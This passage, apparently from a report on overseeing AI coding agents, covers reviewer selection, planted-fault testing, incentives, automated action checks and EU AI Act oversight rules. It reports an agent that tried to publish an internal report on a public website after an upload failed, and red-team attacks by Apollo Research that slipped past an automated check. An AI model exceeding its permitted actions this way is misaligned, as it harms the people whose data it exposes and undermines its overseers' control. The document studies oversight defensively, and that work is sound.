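Time spent using the tool is a poor basis for choosing a reviewer. In the two studies of faulty AI-written code, experience with AI did not predict who found the faults, and programming skill predicted it in only one. Job title is therefore also a weak guide, and the team can learn more by planting faults of the relevant kind and seeing who finds them. The best reviewer for refund code may be someone who knows the billing rules well and has never used the agent.

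If only two people know the billing rules, they will have to review every refund change, and they will tire. Passi and Singh want organisations to give overseers dedicated time, training and the authority to halt an agent, instead of adding review to a full workload. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not be someone who benefits from approval. Because an independent reviewer knows less about what the user wanted, the user should write down the purpose of each task and what the agent may access or change.

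The amount of reviewing also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. A team that compares agents only by accuracy would overlook the extra reviewing.

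Reviewers' skills may fade if the agent does all the programming. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that they need regular practice without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Half a day a week would take a tenth of their working time, and no trial has shown that such practice helps people catch an agent's faults. That time is easier to justify if they spend it writing code in the areas they review, since the team gets useful work even if the practice doesn't improve their reviewing.

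Rotating overseers addresses fatigue. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, reports that performance in tasks with rare targets often falls within 30 minutes, and within five to ten if the task is very demanding. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes. A programmer who hands over a half-read change loses track of the code, so reviewers should finish a change before rotating.

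### Limits and incentives

To counter risk compensation, a team can set limits that users can't loosen to work faster. Anthropic's automated check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own rules. A team can go further by giving the agent an account that can't change live data or reach the backups. This caps the severity, *S*, in the earlier formula for harm, *N* × *m* × *S*, even if users hand over more work and check less of it. If his agent had used such an account, Alexey Grigorev could have restored his course database himself instead of depending on a copy that Amazon happened to keep.

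Fixed limits sometimes block necessary work, such as an urgent repair to a live database. The team needs a way to grant exceptions, for example by having a second person approve access that expires the same day. If the team grants exceptions every day, the second person will get used to approving them.

Incentives matter because someone else often has to deal with the faults an overseer misses. Suppose that one draft in ten is faulty and that clearing up a missed fault takes 600 minutes. By Lijo's formula, an overseer who loses all 600 minutes herself should check each draft for 12.3 minutes. If a customer loses 540 of them and she counts only her own 60, checking is worth her time only if the error rate exceeds 10%, up from 0.85%, so her best choice is not to check at all. A reward worth 540 minutes for every fault she catches would make it worth checking each draft for 12.3 minutes again.

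Reviewers could game such a reward by reporting one problem as five, or by approving a bad plan and then collecting the reward for catching the resulting faults. Mitchell and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to improve it. They would remove targets for the volume of output and reward good oversight instead. A safer reward would go to the whole team, depend on real faults that an outsider has graded for severity, and shrink when reviewers reject correct work.

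### Whether people should approve single actions

Anthropic's main evidence for automated checks is its experiment with paid testers, but there is other evidence. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the check, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Inside Anthropic, the check stopped an agent from publishing a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

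The check also has drawbacks. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is effective, but it does not say how many of the blocks were justified.

Passi and Singh, in a July 2026 report, and Mitchell and colleagues, in an August 2026 paper, make the opposing case. They object that companies make users responsible for an agent's mistakes without giving users the means to prevent those mistakes. Neither group defends asking people to approve every command. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their value if users have to review everything, and Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies.

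According to Passi and Singh, an overseer needs to know the agent's limits, see what it is doing, control it, and intervene in time. They find that developers focus on intervention, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. The user then risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely.

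Anthropic can say that the testers did poorly because people are bad at this task, and its critics can answer that anyone would be bad at it with a short prompt and little knowledge of the project. An experiment could help settle this, though neither side reports one. Half of the testers would see only the command, and the other half would see a plain statement of what the command would destroy and whether anyone could restore it. If the second group still missed most of the commands, Anthropic's case would be much stronger.

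Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to judge search results. They reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The experiments suggest that adaptation depends on feedback. Programmers improved after seeing their first results, while drivers in partly automated cars, who rarely learned what they had missed, became less attentive.

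People can improve an agent's work during a task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that a person could steer did better than fully autonomous ones. But helping an agent reach a better result is different from spotting one dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones.

For routine commands in a project with good backups, the evidence supports using the automated check. For high-stakes changes to live systems, even Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. In practice, both sides would have people make fewer decisions and focus on the important ones. They still disagree about responsibility, which an automated check does not settle. When the check misses something, the user may have to answer for an action she was never asked about.

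### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Most coding agents fall outside this category. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically. Article 14 places this duty on the provider, although the World Economic Forum article presents it as a duty on overseers to stay alert. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

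Awareness alone may achieve little. In the spacecraft experiment, most students who had only been warned about the aid still missed its first failure. Article 14 calls for effective oversight but sets no detection rate by which to judge it.

These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a law amending the Act came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products.

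### A week's schedule for one team

Suppose five programmers share a coding agent that produces 100 changes a week. Twenty of the changes affect payments, customer data or live systems and take 45 minutes each to review. The other 80 take 10 minutes each. Each week, a colleague outside the team also plants 10 faults, five in each group, in copies of real changes. The system will not merge these copies.

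Reviewing all of this takes 1,975 minutes a week, or 79 minutes per person per day, which fits into two sessions of about 40 minutes. The planted faults take up 14% of that time. An automated check handles single commands, the agent's account can't reach the backups, and nobody reviews a change they requested. The table shows what the team does besides its daily reviews.

| Day | Activity | Problem it addresses |
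|---|---|---|
| Monday | Assign the week's reviews by skill; if the agent has a new version, rerun its past failures and plan extra checks | Weak expertise, misplaced trust |
| Tuesday | Review the agent's plans for the week's larger tasks | Habituation to prompts |
| Wednesday | Spend half a day programming without the agent, in areas that each person reviews | Fading skill |
| Thursday | Have an outside colleague re-examine five approved changes in full | Faults that nobody noticed |
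| Friday | Discuss the planted and real faults that reviewers missed; decide on requests to loosen the agent's limits | Misplaced trust, risk compensation |

The main measure is the share of planted faults that reviewers find before approving a change. Reviewers get each result straight away, but a weekly rate based on 10 faults means little because its margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way. If the team found 78 of the 120 faults planted over 12 weeks, its detection rate would be 65%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 74%. Comparing two 12-week periods would reliably reveal a difference of about 18 points but would probably miss a difference of 5.

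The team can also use this rate to estimate how many real faults reviewers missed. If reviewers found 26 real faults in the same 12 weeks, and real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 26/0.65 = 40 in total and reviewers missed 14. The airport results suggest that real faults may be harder to find. If reviewers catch only half of them, there were 52 and reviewers missed 26. The team can use Thursday's re-examinations to check roughly which estimate is closer.

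Evaluation should cover more than detection. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends also measuring the quality of interventions, the time and mental effort they take, and how well people recover from failures. For this team, the most important addition is the share of correct changes that reviewers send back. If detection rises from 65% to 80% while wrongly rejected changes rise from 5% to 30%, the reviewers may only have become more suspicious.

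Unlike approval rates, the detection rate for planted faults doesn't change just because the agent improves, since the team decides how difficult those faults are. If the team keeps the difficulty constant and uses fresh examples, it can track the same reviewers' performance as they gain experience with the agent. If they spend less time on each change but find as many planted faults as before, they have probably learned where to look. If they also find fewer, they have become less effective overseers, even if the agent now makes so few mistakes that nobody has noticed.
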